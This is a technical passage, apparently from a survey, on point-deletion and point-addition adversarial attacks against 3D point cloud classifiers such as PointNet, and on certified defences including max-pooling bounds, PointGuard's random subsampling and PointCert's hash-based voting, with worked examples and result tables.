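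Deleting 200 of 1,024 points in this way cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% for 200 random deletions. A simpler attack, which repeatedly deletes the points that supply the most pooled features, cut it to 58.1%. The simpler attack probably did less damage because it counts features without measuring their effect on the label. The gradient attack also cut accuracy from about 90% to 58.5% for PointNet++ and to 64.2% for DGCNN. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), deleting 100 or 200 points has become a popular test.

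Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack deletes critical points one at a time, keeps each deletion that does not raise the network's confidence in the correct label, and updates the critical set as other points become critical. It then restores any points whose deletion was unnecessary. The table gives PointNet's accuracy on 200 objects from each of two datasets. The KITTI objects are cars, trucks and other things cut out of real LiDAR scans of streets.

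| Share of points deleted | ModelNet40, random | ModelNet40, chosen | KITTI, random | KITTI, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 25% | 79.4% | 17.9% | 72.5% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 4.1% | 72.0% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 74.3% | 0% | 68.5% | 0% |

The attacker can find the critical points without knowing the network's weights, by deleting one point at a time and checking whether the output changes. On KITTI, this version did the same damage but took 24 seconds per object instead of 5.

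Wicker and Kwiatkowska also argue that their algorithm would find the smallest successful deletion if it tried every order of the critical points, so failing to find one would prove robustness. Trying every order of hundreds of points is infeasible. The argument also has a gap, because the algorithm skips deletions that raise confidence in the correct label and so can miss two points that change the label only when both are deleted.

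Some of the accuracy is lost because the deletions make a cloud look like a different object. The points that Zheng and colleagues deleted tended to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp, and people also took some of the remaining clouds for other objects. A classifier should not be certified as robust to deletions that turn one object into another.

### A deterministic certificate for deletion

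The theorem certifies only the deletion of non-critical points, and Lorenz and colleagues likewise object that it does not consider an adversary. Sorting each feature's values across the points gives a certificate against any r deletions. After r deletions, at least one of the r + 1 points with the largest values remains, so the pooled feature is at least the (r + 1)-th largest value. Deletion cannot raise a maximum, so the feature is also no higher than before.

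For the five-point cloud, this gives the following limits.

| Deletions | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Lowest "chair" score | Highest "lamp" score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 9 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 13 | 7 | certified |
| 2 | 3 to 9 | 3 to 6 | 2 to 7 | 6 | 7 | inconclusive |

In fact, "chair" survives any two deletions. The worst choice is to delete a and b, which leaves pooled features of 3, 5 and 7, and "chair" still wins by 8 to 7. The limits are too loose because they bound each feature separately, but lowering both of the first two features to 3 requires deleting a, b and c. Deleting all three changes the label to "lamp", which wins by 7 to 5.

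In a real PointNet, bound propagation can carry the 1,024 intervals through the three layers of the classification head. The surviving points do not move, so their features are known exactly and the layers before the pooling need no bounds. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of those layers, a partial sort for each feature and one pass of bounds through the head. This should take far less time than checking rotations with 3DCertify. The method does not cover PointNets with T-Nets, because deleting a point can change the T-Nets' matrices and so the features of all the surviving points.

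The intervals are narrow when many points have nearly the largest value, as on a broad flat surface, and wide when a feature responds only to a small part of the shape. If only ten points on a lamp's base activate a feature, deleting those ten removes the signal. More points on the same surface should narrow the intervals for a fixed r, whereas larger clouds made 3DCertify's rotation bounds looser.

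For 200 deletions from 1,024 points, the lower limit is the 201st largest value, so about 80% of the points have values at or below it. Intervals that wide will rarely give a certificate. No proof method could certify more than 44.3% of the test objects for the PointNet that Zheng and colleagues attacked. Nobody seems to have measured how many deletions the sorting method can certify on ModelNet40. For a network with ordinary training, the number is probably closer to a few points than to 200.

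The closest published version is for graph neural networks, which combine the features of linked nodes. A PointNet without T-Nets resembles a graph in which every point is linked to one central node, and deleting a point is like deleting its link. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the same limits for max pooling over a node's neighbours and proves that some permitted change reaches each limit. Its formula also accepts a range of values for each neighbour instead of one known value, so a version for point clouds could cover deletions combined with small shifts or rotations.

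Their verifier, GNNev, removes the remaining slack with a constraint solver that has one yes-or-no variable per link, so deleting a link affects all the features it carries at once. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, instead split an inconclusive problem into two cases, one where a particular link stays and one where it goes, and repeat as needed. For two deletions from the five-point cloud, three cases are enough:

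- If b stays, the "chair" score is at least 8 + 6 = 14.
- If b goes and a stays, it is at least 9 + 3 = 12.
- If both go, it is 3 + 5 = 8.

The "lamp" score never exceeds 7, so the label is certified. It is uncertain whether this works for a real PointNet. GNNev slowed down with max pooling once it had to allow five or more deletions, and a point cloud may have a thousand points that an attacker could delete. Nobody seems to have published a version for point clouds.

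### Why added points are harder

Deleting a point can lower only the features that it supplies, and each falls only to the next-largest value. An added point can raise all the features at once, up to the largest values that the network produces anywhere the point could go. In the example, one new point with features (0, 0, 20) makes "lamp" win by 20 to 15. Agreement among the original points gives no protection, because max pooling ignores how many points agree.

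Adding any number of points inside the upper-bound shape does not change PointNet's output. Qi and colleagues mapped this region by running points from a cube around the object through the network, and an attacker can do the same to find where to place points outside it. When trained with outliers, PointNet kept more than 80% accuracy with 20% of the points replaced by random outliers, but an attacker could choose more damaging points.

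GNNev can certify against added links because they come from a finite list of nodes whose features it can bound, but a new point can go anywhere. Since a point has only three coordinates, a verifier could divide the space into small cells and check each one, as 3DCertify does with ranges of rotation angles. With 100 cells along each axis, there are a million cells to check for one added point, but about 500 billion pairs of cells for two. Moving a point raises the same problem because it amounts to deleting one point and adding another. Voting over subsets of the cloud avoids this problem because each added point can affect only some of the votes.

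### Other ways to pool

If feature values are bounded, average pooling limits the influence of a single point to about 1/N of the total, but it is less accurate than max pooling. On ModelNet40, Qi and colleagues measured 87.1% accuracy with max pooling, 83.8% with average pooling and 83.0% with attention, a weighted average whose weights the network learns.

Median pooling limits the effect of added and moved points as well as deleted ones. If an attacker alters r points, the median of a feature can move by at most about r places in the sorted list of original values. With 50 altered points out of 1,024, the median stays roughly between the 45th and 55th percentiles. A verifier could pass these intervals through the head as it does for max pooling.

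A model that resists changes to a few points may still be vulnerable to small shifts of every point. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) compared pooling methods under shifts of up to 0.05 per coordinate. They trained each PointNet on clouds altered by a seven-step gradient attack and tested it against a 200-step one. They did not test deletion.

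| Pooling | Accuracy on ModelNet40 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Attention | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| FSPool (sorting) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorting) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorting) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Median pooling looked strong against a one-step attack, with 77.6% accuracy compared with 72.8% for max pooling. Sun and colleagues found that gradient attacks need many more steps to succeed against median pooling. The seven-step attack used in training therefore produced weak examples, and the network did not learn to resist stronger attacks. Max pooling limits training in a different way, because each feature sends a gradient back to only one point and the network learns little from the rest.

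Sun and colleagues introduced DeepSym, which sorts the values of each feature and feeds the sorted list to a small five-layer network that outputs one number. Max pooling is the special case that keeps only the first entry. When trained with a stronger 20-step attack, DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 18.5% for max pooling. These figures are upper bounds on robustness, and DeepSym has no certificate. The sorting argument extends to it in principle, because after r deletions the i-th largest value lies between the old i-th and (i + r)-th values. A proof would also have to cover how DeepSym resamples the sorted list when the number of points changes.

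Two earlier defences kept max pooling but filtered its input, and Sun and colleagues broke both with adaptive attacks, which are designed around a known defence. DUP-Net, which discards outlying points, had 84.5% accuracy under an attack on the undefended classifier but 0% under an adaptive attack. GvG-PointNet++ predicts the object's centre from each neighbourhood and discards neighbourhoods whose prediction is far off. An attack on those predictions made it discard useful features, reducing its accuracy to 0% with shifts of up to 0.05 per coordinate.

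## Voting over random subsets of points

One added point can raise every pooled feature of a PointNet, but it cannot affect a run of the network that never receives it. PointGuard, by Liu and colleagues, therefore draws k points from the cloud at random without replacement and has a base classifier label this sub-cloud. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most frequent label. If an attacker alters 30 points of a 2,048-point cloud and each sub-cloud has 16 points, about 79% of the sub-clouds contain no altered point, so their labels stay the same. The certificate assumes that the attacker can change the labels of the rest at will.

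### Counting the votes an attacker can change

Imagine first that the classifier labels every possible sub-cloud. A cloud of n points has C(n, k) sub-clouds of k points, where C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!). Suppose the altered cloud has t points and shares s of them with the original. Then:

- C(s, k) sub-clouds contain only shared points. They occur in both clouds and keep their labels.
- C(n, k) − C(s, k) sub-clouds contain a point that the attacker removed, so their votes disappear.
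- C(t, k) − C(s, k) sub-clouds contain a point that the attacker introduced, so their votes are new.

In the worst case, every lost vote was for the top label and every new vote goes to the runner-up. Take a cloud of five points, {a, b, c, d, e}, with k = 2. Of its ten pairs, eight vote "chair" and two vote "lamp".

| Change | Votes lost | New votes | "Chair" at least | "Lamp" at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
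| Delete e | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | certified |
| Add f | 0 | 5 | 8 | 7 | certified |
| Move e to e′ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | inconclusive |

In general, let pA and pB be the vote shares of the top label and the runner-up. Comparing the two worst-case totals and dividing by C(n, k) shows that the label cannot change if

pA − pB > 1 + C(t, k)/C(n, k) − 2 C(s, k)/C(n, k)

The left side is the vote margin. Each kind of attack on r points fixes t and s.

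| Attack | t | s | The vote margin must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify r points | n | n − r | 2 (1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)) |
| Add r points | n + r | n | C(n + r, k)/C(n, k) − 1 |
| Delete r points | n − r | n − r | 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k) |

Certifying against modification requires twice the margin that deletion does, because modifying points both removes votes and adds new ones. Wherever the modification condition holds, it also covers any mix of additions, deletions and modifications of the same perturbation size, since no such mix needs a larger margin.

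Liu and colleagues derive the same conditions from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests that identifies the worst classifier with given vote shares. Levine and Feizi (2019) had already treated the modification case for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. They blanked out all but k random pixels and proved that modifying r of an image's n pixels changes any label's vote share by at most 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k). PointGuard extended the argument to inputs whose size changes.

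### What the tightness theorem covers

Liu and colleagues also proved that their bound is tight, meaning that no formula based only on the vote shares can certify a larger perturbation. For any r above the certified perturbation size, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares for which at most r changes to the cloud can change the voted label or cause a tie.

The theorem covers even a contrived classifier that gives the top label to every sub-cloud containing a point the attacker will remove, and the runner-up's label to every sub-cloud containing a new point. A real PointNet would often keep its label, because a changed point that supplies no maximum does not affect max pooling. PointGuard may therefore withstand many more changes than it certifies, but proving that would require information about the network.

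### Thirty altered points out of 2,048

With n = 2,048, k = 16 and r = 30, the chance that a sub-cloud misses all 30 points is

C(2018, 16)/C(2048, 16) = (2018/2048) × (2017/2047) × … × (2003/2033) ≈ 0.789

Certifying against modification therefore requires a margin above 2 × 0.211 ≈ 0.42, and certifying against deletion requires a margin above 0.21. For addition, C(2078, 16)/C(2048, 16) ≈ 1.26, so the margin must exceed 0.26. If only two labels receive votes, the top label needs about 71% of the votes to be certified against modification, 63% against addition and 61% against deletion.

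Even if all 10,000 sampled sub-clouds get the same label, PointGuard can only guarantee that the margin is at least 0.997. That certifies up to 86 modified points, 90 added points or 634 deleted points.

The method can certify at most 86 modified points, however many sub-clouds are sampled, because with 87, more than half of all sub-clouds could contain a modified point and the attacker could win the vote. The limit for deletion comes from the finite sample. Deletion creates no new sub-clouds, so if every sub-cloud of the original cloud gets the label "chair", every sub-cloud of the remaining points does too. Taking 100,000 samples instead of 10,000 would raise the deletion limit from 634 to about 820.

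### Estimating the vote shares

A 2,048-point cloud has about 4 × 10³⁹ sub-clouds of 16 points, so PointGuard estimates the vote shares from 10,000 of them and uses the Clopper-Pearson method to compute exact confidence limits on each share. Liu and colleagues allow a total error probability of 0.01% per object and divide it equally among the categories. With 40 categories, each limit fails with a probability of at most 0.00025%. Because the limits hold for all categories at once, the same 10,000 samples can both choose the label and certify it, whereas Cohen and colleagues need a separate batch for each step.

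Suppose 9,000 sub-clouds vote "chair" and 1,000 vote "lamp". The lower limit for "chair" is about 0.885 and the upper limit for "lamp" is about 0.115, so the margin is 0.77 rather than the 0.80 given by the raw vote shares. PointGuard therefore certifies about 60 modified points instead of 64. It abstains if the lower limit for the top label does not exceed the upper limit for the runner-up.

The method runs the network 10,000 times per object, on 16 points each time. These runs process 160,000 points in total, about as many as 78 ordinary runs on the full cloud, but PointNet's classification head adds the same amount of computation to every run, however few points it uses. Using 1,000 samples would cut the computation by a factor of ten. The limit for a unanimous vote would fall only from 86 to 83 modified points, but from 634 to 417 deleted points. Liu and colleagues tested 1,000, 5,000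 and 10,000 samples and found that certified accuracy changed little once the number was large enough.

If an attack close to the certified limit leaves the vote nearly tied, a program that draws new samples may still abstain or return the wrong label, as with votes over rotated copies.

Fixing the random seed would make the method deterministic, but Zhang and colleagues tried this and got low certified accuracy. The chosen sub-clouds depend on the number of points in the cloud and their order in the list. One added point can alter both, which in the worst case changes every sub-cloud.

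### Sampling before any other step

The proof requires the shared points to be identical in both clouds. Many programs first scale a cloud to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. If an attacker adds one point at distance 5 from the centre, this scaling moves every other point to a fifth of its original distance from the centre, so the two clouds no longer share any points. The program must therefore draw the sub-clouds first and scale each one separately. The scaling is then part of the base classifier, and the theorem holds for any base classifier.

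Sampling before aligning also protects alignment by principal component analysis (PCA). A single distant point can turn the axes of a whole cloud by 34°, as in the earlier example, but if the program aligns each sub-cloud separately, the point affects only the sub-clouds that contain it. With k = 16 and 2,048 points, fewer than 1% of sub-clouds contain it.

Voting over random subsets also certifies against rotation and point edits together if the base classifier is exactly rotation-invariant. Rotating the cloud then doesn't change the label of any sub-cloud, so the vote shares stay the same. The certificate for r altered points therefore still holds when the attacker also rotates the altered cloud by any angle. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate an invariant network is on sub-clouds of 16 points.

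### Results on ModelNet40

Liu and colleagues used PointNet as the base classifier and clouds of 2,048 points, with k = 16. At 30 modified points, PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7%, while an undefended PointNet scored 0% under attack. At 50, 100 and 150 deleted points, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%.

All the certificates depend on the same vote margins, so each of these figures also applies to other attacks. The table converts them using the conditions above. The measured figures are those for 30 modified points and for 50, 100 and 150 deleted points.

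| Vote margin above | Certified accuracy | Modified points | Added points | Deleted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 73.4% | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| 0.42 | 69.7% | 30 | 45 | 68 |
| 0.55 | 64.3% | 40 | 56 | 100 |
| 0.71 | 53.5% | 54 | 69 | 150 |

More than half of the test objects are thus classified correctly with a margin above 0.7, even though each vote is based on only 16 points.

DUP-Net, the defence that discards outlying points, was 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% accurate against one attack that deleted 50, 100 and 150 points respectively. PointGuard's accuracies are three to four percentage points lower, but they hold for every possible deletion of the same number of points.

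Liu and colleagues also tested DGCNN on objects from ScanNet, a collection of scanned rooms. These clouds include colour, so each point has six numbers. Again, the undefended network's accuracy quickly fell to zero as the number of added or modified points grew, while PointGuard's certified accuracy stayed high.

### Converting a Gaussian radius into a point count

Liu and colleagues also compared PointGuard with Gaussian smoothing, which certifies a prediction as long as the combined (ℓ2) movement of all points stays within a radius δ. If an attacker moves r points by up to λ each, the combined movement is at most λ√r, so the certified number of points is δ²/λ², rounded down.

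With λ = 2√3 for ModelNet40, covering 30 points would take a radius of 2√3 × √30 ≈ 19. Since the radius cannot exceed about 4σ, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of nearly 5 on an object of radius 1. In the experiment, which used σ = 0.5, smoothing certified 0% of the objects at 30 modified points.

This result depends on how far the points can move. If the attacker can move each point by at most 0.1, a radius of 2 covers 400 points, more than PointGuard can certify with k = 16. Gaussian smoothing is therefore better suited to attacks that move many points slightly, and PointGuard to attacks that move a few points any distance.

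### The size of the sub-clouds

A smaller k makes each sub-cloud less likely to contain an altered point but harder to classify. Liu and colleagues compared k = 8, 16 and 128. For a 2,048-point cloud, the conditions give these limits.

| k | Sub-clouds that contain one of 30 modified points | Margin needed for 30 modified points | Most modified points certifiable with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
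| 8 | 11% | 0.22 | 169 |
| 16 | 21% | 0.42 | 86 |
| 128 | 86% | impossible | 10 |

In the experiments, a smaller subset size k lowered accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell more slowly as the number of altered points grew.

These limits explain why PointGuard did poorly in a later comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points and chose k = 256 so that its accuracy without an attack would match that of their own method, which groups points by hashing. PointGuard certified no objects at 50 altered points, because with k = 256 it cannot certify more than 26 modified points out of 10,000, even if every vote agrees. With k = 16 the limit would be 422 points, or 4.2% of the cloud, the same share as 86 points out of 2,048, but its accuracy without an attack would be lower.

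Zhang and colleagues also attacked both PointGuard and their own method. When the attack deleted thousands of points, PointGuard stayed more accurate because each of its sub-clouds still had k points.

A network trained on full clouds does badly on sub-clouds of 16 points, which look very different. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced every cloud in each training batch with a random sub-cloud of itself. This substantially improved certified accuracy on both datasets and requires training only one network.

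### Later subsampling certificates

The formula has not improved since 2021. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, derives the same expression, 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k), for the chance that a random subset contains a tampered record. It also proves that the bound is exact when subsampling is the only source of randomness. Zhang and colleagues adapted an image certificate to point clouds. Their method keeps a few random points and replaces the rest with a special value. Its certified accuracy was similar to PointGuard's, but it covers only modified points, not added or deleted ones.

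*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to multiple sensors. It draws a separate random subset from each sensor's data, such as a camera image and a LiDAR depth image, and classifies the subsets together. A joint sample is safe only if none of its subsets contains an altered element, so the chances multiply. For example, if 90% of the camera subsets and 80% of the LiDAR subsets contain no altered element, 72% of the joint samples are safe. With a single sensor, *MMCert*'s certification condition has the same form as PointGuard's.

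*AdaptDel* (2025) certifies sequence classifiers by deleting random elements at a rate that can vary with the input. Its bounds depend on the vote share and the longest common subsequence of the original and altered inputs. For point clouds, the counterpart would be the number of shared points. A variable rate could suit LiDAR, where a nearby car may return thousands of points and a distant one only a few dozen, but nobody seems to have adapted the method to point clouds.

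An attacker who adds several hundred points in one place exceeds PointGuard's limit of 90. *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues) instead uses a form of randomized smoothing that limits the added cluster's radius but not its number of points.

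## Voting over hashed groups of points

PointGuard's certificates have a small chance of being wrong because they rest on random samples. PointCert (Zhang et al., 2023) removes that chance by splitting the cloud with a fixed rule. Each point goes into exactly one of m groups, a base classifier labels each group, and the most common label becomes the prediction. An attacker who adds or deletes one point alters only one group, so the certificate follows from counting the groups with each label.

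### Splitting a cloud with a hash

The rule must send a point to the same group whatever the other points are. A point's place in the list cannot determine its group, because one extra point at the front would shift all the others. PointCert therefore uses the point's own values. It writes the coordinates, and any extra values such as colour, as one string of text. A hash function turns the string into a large whole number, and the remainder after dividing by m is the group number:

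group = Hash(text of x, y and z) mod m

With m = 400, for example, a hash value of 1,234,567 leaves a remainder of 167, so the point goes into group 167.

Zhang and colleagues assign points to groups with MD5, a cryptographic hash function whose outputs are spread almost evenly. This divides a cloud of 10,000 points into 400 groups of about 25 points, and most groups have between 15 and 35. They also tried a simpler rule, which averages a point's coordinates and uses the first four digits of the average. The groups were less equal in size, and certified accuracy was lower because groups with very few points are hard to classify.

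### Counting the altered groups

A group without altered points is exactly the same as before, so it gets the same label. Suppose the top label has M_A votes and the runner-up has M_B. An added or deleted point alters one group. A modified point alters at most two, the one it leaves and the one it enters. Let τ be 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for modified points, so that t altered points change at most τt groups. In the worst case, all of these groups switch from the top label to the runner-up. The top label still wins if M_A − τt is larger than M_B + τt, or equal to it when ties go to the top label. This gives

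t ≤ (M_A − M_B) / (2τ)

PointCert breaks ties by a fixed order of the labels, because a random choice would make the guarantee probabilistic. If the runner-up comes before the winning label in that order, M_B + 1 replaces M_B in the formula.

Suppose 300 of 400 groups vote "chair", 60 vote "lamp" and 40 vote for other labels.

| Change | Groups altered, at most | "Chair" votes, at least | "Lamp" votes, at most | Result |
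|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 points added or deleted | 120 | 180 | 180 | certified if ties go to "chair" |
| 121 points added or deleted | 121 | 179 | 181 | inconclusive |
| 60 points modified | 120 | 180 | 180 | certified if ties go to "chair" |
| 61 points modified | 122 | 178 | 182 | inconclusive |

If ties go to "lamp", the certified sizes are 119 for added or deleted points and 59 for modified points. The limit for modified points also covers any mix of additions, deletions and modifications. Even if all 400 groups agree, PointCert can certify at most 200 added or deleted points, or 100 modified ones.

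Zhang and colleagues proved that no larger size can be certified without assumptions about the base classifier. Their worst case requires the attacker to alter a different "chair" group with each point. An attacker can do this easily because anyone can compute MD5, and moving a new point by a tiny amount sends it to an unrelated group. Putting a point in a chosen group takes about 400 tries on average. If 120 added points landed in random groups instead, they would alter only about 104 groups, about 78 of them "chair" groups, leaving "chair" with about 222 votes and "lamp" with at most about 148.

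### Results, and three ways to get a base classifier

On ModelNet40, with all 10,000 points of each object, PointCert reached a certified accuracy of 79% against any 50 perturbed points. Certifying 50 perturbed points requires a lead of 200 votes, which is half the number of groups. The correct label therefore had at least this lead for 79% of the test objects, although each group had only about 25 points. The same lead certifies 100 added or deleted points. For comparison, adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 substantially reduced the accuracy of an undefended network.

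These figures are for PointNet, and DGCNN gave nearly the same certified accuracy. With fewer groups, each group has more points and the vote is more accurate without an attack, but each altered point affects a larger share of the votes.

The 79% figure requires a base classifier trained on groups. Zhang and colleagues split every training object in the same way as the test objects and give each group the object's label. They also consider a customer who receives a classifier that someone else trained on full clouds. Applying that classifier directly to the groups gave the lowest certified accuracy.

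Such a customer can improve the result without retraining the classifier, by putting a point completion network in front of it. This network takes a group and generates a full cloud, which the classifier then labels. Zhang and colleagues train it to minimise

(completion error) + λ × (classification error)

The completion error is the average distance from each generated point to the nearest real point, plus the average distance from each real point to the nearest generated one. The classification error measures how badly the classifier labels the generated clouds. Without the classification error, the completed clouds were harder for the classifier to label. When λ was too large, the clouds no longer resembled the object. The best λ was around 0.0005.

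Completion gave a certified accuracy between those of the other two approaches. It needs some of the customer's own data. In the experiments, the customer had half of the training objects, with labels for a quarter of them. More labels helped, as did pretraining the completion network on ShapeNet objects. A customer who can only query the classifier can train a copy of it on the answers and use the copy to train the completion network. This worked about as well as having the original.

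The certificate stays valid in all three cases. The completion network processes each group separately, so it counts as part of the base classifier.

### Compared with random sub-clouds

PointCert takes less computation than PointGuard, which uses 10,000 runs by default. PointCert's 400 groups contain 10,000 points in total, the same number as one ordinary run on the full cloud, although the classification head runs 400 times. PointCert classifies an object in less than 0.51 seconds. *APC* (2026), which describes a defence that corrects the input cloud, reports that randomized smoothing defences need 100 to 10,000 runs plus extra training.

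A deterministic certificate is also easier to use. The same votes produce and certify the label, so the deployed program cannot abstain or return a different label when it runs again on the same cloud. The risk of false certificates, which Zhang and colleagues consider unacceptable for systems that classify objects constantly, matters less than it seems because PointGuard can reduce it with little loss in certified size. For a 75% to 25% vote with 25-point sub-clouds, cutting the chance of error from one in ten thousand to one in a billion lowers the certified size from about 103 modified points to about 99.

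With the same vote shares, random sub-clouds certify robustness to more altered points than PointCert's hashed groups do. The table uses a cloud of 10,000 points and a vote of 75% to 25%. Each random sub-cloud has 25 points, the average size of a PointCert group, and the figures for random sub-clouds allow for the sampling error from 10,000 draws.

| Change | PointCert, 400 groups | PointGuard, k = 25 |
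|---|---|---|
| Modified points | 50 | about 100 |
| Added points | 100 | about 150 |
| Deleted points | 100 | about 240 |

An attacker who adds or deletes a point changes the hashed group that contains it, so that group's vote can switch from the top label to any other, including the runner-up. With random subsampling, adding a point only adds votes, and deleting one only removes them.

PointGuard certified 0% of objects at 50 perturbed points, compared with PointCert's 79%, because Zhang and colleagues ran it with random samples of k = 256 points to match PointCert's accuracy without an attack. Liu and colleagues used k = 16 on 2,048-point clouds, and the vote margin was above 0.33 for 73.4% of objects. Sixteen random points from a surface look much the same whether the full cloud has 2,048 points or 10,000, so the margins should be similar on the larger clouds. With 10,000 points, a margin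 of 0.33 would certify about 110 modified points, more than PointCert can certify even with a unanimous vote.

Zhang and colleagues found that with smaller values of k, PointGuard tolerated more altered points but was much less accurate without an attack. They attribute this to the error in estimating vote shares from samples, but that error is only a few percentage points, so it should matter only for objects with nearly tied votes. A hashed group of 25 points is also almost the same as a random sample of 25, so a network trained equally well on both should label them equally well. The difference may come from how they trained the networks, but neither paper explains it.

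PointGuard did better than PointCert when Zhang and colleagues deleted thousands of points. Deleting 8,000 of 10,000 points leaves only about five in each hashed group. Neither certificate covers that many deletions. PointCert certifies at most 200 deleted points, while PointGuard certifies at most about 230 with k = 256 and could certify up to about 3,100 with k = 16.

The addition attack on PointCert was probably weak. It looked for the point that would most increase the average error if added to every group, but an added point enters only one. A stronger attack would choose a group, find the most damaging point for it, and then adjust the point slightly until it hashes to that group. PointCert's accuracy under attack may therefore be lower than the paper reports, though never below its certified accuracy.

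With a fixed number of points per vote, both methods certify a roughly fixed share of the cloud. With groups of 25, PointCert gets only 41 votes from a 1,024-point cloud, so it can certify at most 10 modified points. PointGuard with k = 25 could certify up to 27, because it can draw as many sub-clouds as necessary from a small cloud. Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert still did better than PointGuard on reduced clouds.

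### Steps that must come after the split

Like PointGuard, PointCert must split the raw cloud before any step in which one added point can change many other points. The table shows how many of 400 groups one added point can alter if such a step comes before the split.

| Step before the split | Groups that one added point can alter |
|---|---|
| Discarding points outside a fixed box | 1 |
| Replacing the points in each cell of a fixed grid by their average | 2 |
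| Moving the cloud's average position to zero | all 400 |
| Scaling the cloud to fit a sphere | all 400 |
| Aligning the cloud by principal component analysis (PCA) | all 400 |
| Farthest point sampling | up to 400 |

Adding a point at distance 5 to a cloud of 10,000 points centred on zero moves the average position by 0.0005. Re-centring the cloud would change every point by that amount. Since MD5 gives unrelated outputs for slightly different texts, each point would have a 1 in 400 chance of staying in its group, so about 25 of the 10,000 would stay.

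After the split, the program can centre and scale each group separately. The centre of 25 points typically differs from the object's centre by about a tenth of the object's radius, so the base classifier should be trained on groups centred in this way. The program must also write numbers in one fixed format before hashing them, because "0.5" and "0.50" have different hashes.

Shifting every point slightly has the same effect as re-centring. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to splitting a cloud by position, although the proof for FreqCert, their alternative, fails for other reasons. Such a shift does not usually change the label, because the new groups represent the object as well as the old ones did. In the example with 300 votes for "chair" and 60 for "lamp", if the groups vote independently, the lead of 240 would typically change by about 15 votes. But an attacker could try a million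 tiny shifts and keep the worst, which might reduce the lead by about 70 votes. An object with a smaller lead could then get the wrong label from a shift too small to notice.

### Adding a guarantee against rotation

Rotating the cloud also changes the text of nearly every point, so the groups of the rotated cloud are not rotated copies of the original groups. Even a rotation-invariant base classifier may therefore label them differently, so the vote is not exactly invariant.

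Random subsampling does not have this problem, because it ignores the coordinates. Subsampling a rotated cloud gives the same distribution as rotating a random subsample of the original, so an exactly invariant base classifier gives the same vote shares. Schuchardt and colleagues prove more generally that voting preserves the base classifier's invariance if the distribution of the random copies rotates with the input, a condition that hashing coordinates does not satisfy.

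The theorem with which Schuchardt and Günnemann extended smoothing certificates to rotated clouds places no condition on the kind of certificate. If PointGuard with an invariant base classifier certifies r altered points for a cloud P, the label therefore also holds for every cloud P′ with

min over R of d(P, P′R) ≤ r

where d is the perturbation size. For r = 30, an attacker could replace 30 points anywhere in space and then turn the whole cloud by any angle. One suitable base classifier is the PCA-averaging network that Schuchardt and Günnemann tested. It also centres its input, so applying it to each sub-cloud separately makes the vote independent of where the object is.

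Giving each random sub-cloud its own uniformly random rotation removes the need for a rotation-invariant base classifier, as it does with noisy copies. PointGuard's certificate still holds because the random rotation counts as part of the base classifier. An ordinary PointNet would then have guarantees against both rotations and added, deleted or moved points, with no more network runs than PointGuard needs. The network would have to train on small, freely rotated sub-clouds, and nobody seems to have measured how accurate the vote would be.

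To make a hashed split rotation-invariant, the hash must use something that rotation doesn't change. Later hash-based certificates are mostly for graphs, where each node has an index that meets this requirement. *AGNNCert* (2025) describes GNNCert as hashing node or edge indices to divide a graph into subgraphs, which then vote. GNNCert covers changes to edges or to node features, but not both at once, and *AGNNCert* extends the approach to arbitrary changes. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the same idea to tampered training graphs. It always puts the smaller index of an undirected edge first, so the edge gets the same hash whichever way it is written. The equivalent for a point cloud would be a standard pose, but a pose computed from the whole cloud changes when an attacker adds a point.

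*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) allows the hash to use data the defender knows is clean. For example, it groups edges by the features of the nodes they join. A robot could use a trusted orientation sensor to rotate each cloud to a fixed pose before hashing, but a sensor error of a thousandth of a degree would reassign nearly every point.

Some point clouds include values that rotation does not change, such as colour. Hashing only the colour would keep PointCert's certificate and make the split exactly invariant to rotation. But all points with the same colour would go into the same group, so a plain white chair could end up with a single vote.

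Another option is to hash each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, which does not change under rotation in exact arithmetic. An added point can become the nearest neighbour of at most 12 others, because the directions from it to those points must be at least 60° apart. Each of these may move from one group to another, so one added point can alter up to 25 groups, including the one it joins. The lead of 240 votes would then certify robustness to only four added points instead of 120. Rounding errors would also move some points between groups after a rotation, because a tiny change in a distance gives an unrelated hash.

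The program could also rotate the cloud uniformly at random about a fixed point before hashing, and average the votes over many such rotations. For each rotation, t altered points still change at most τt groups. The average lead is the same for every starting pose and falls by at most 2τt votes, so the certificate covers rotations about that fixed point together with t altered points. But the certificate is probabilistic, and 100 rotations would require 40,000 network runs, four times PointGuard's default.

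## Point-count certificates and physical attacks on LiDAR

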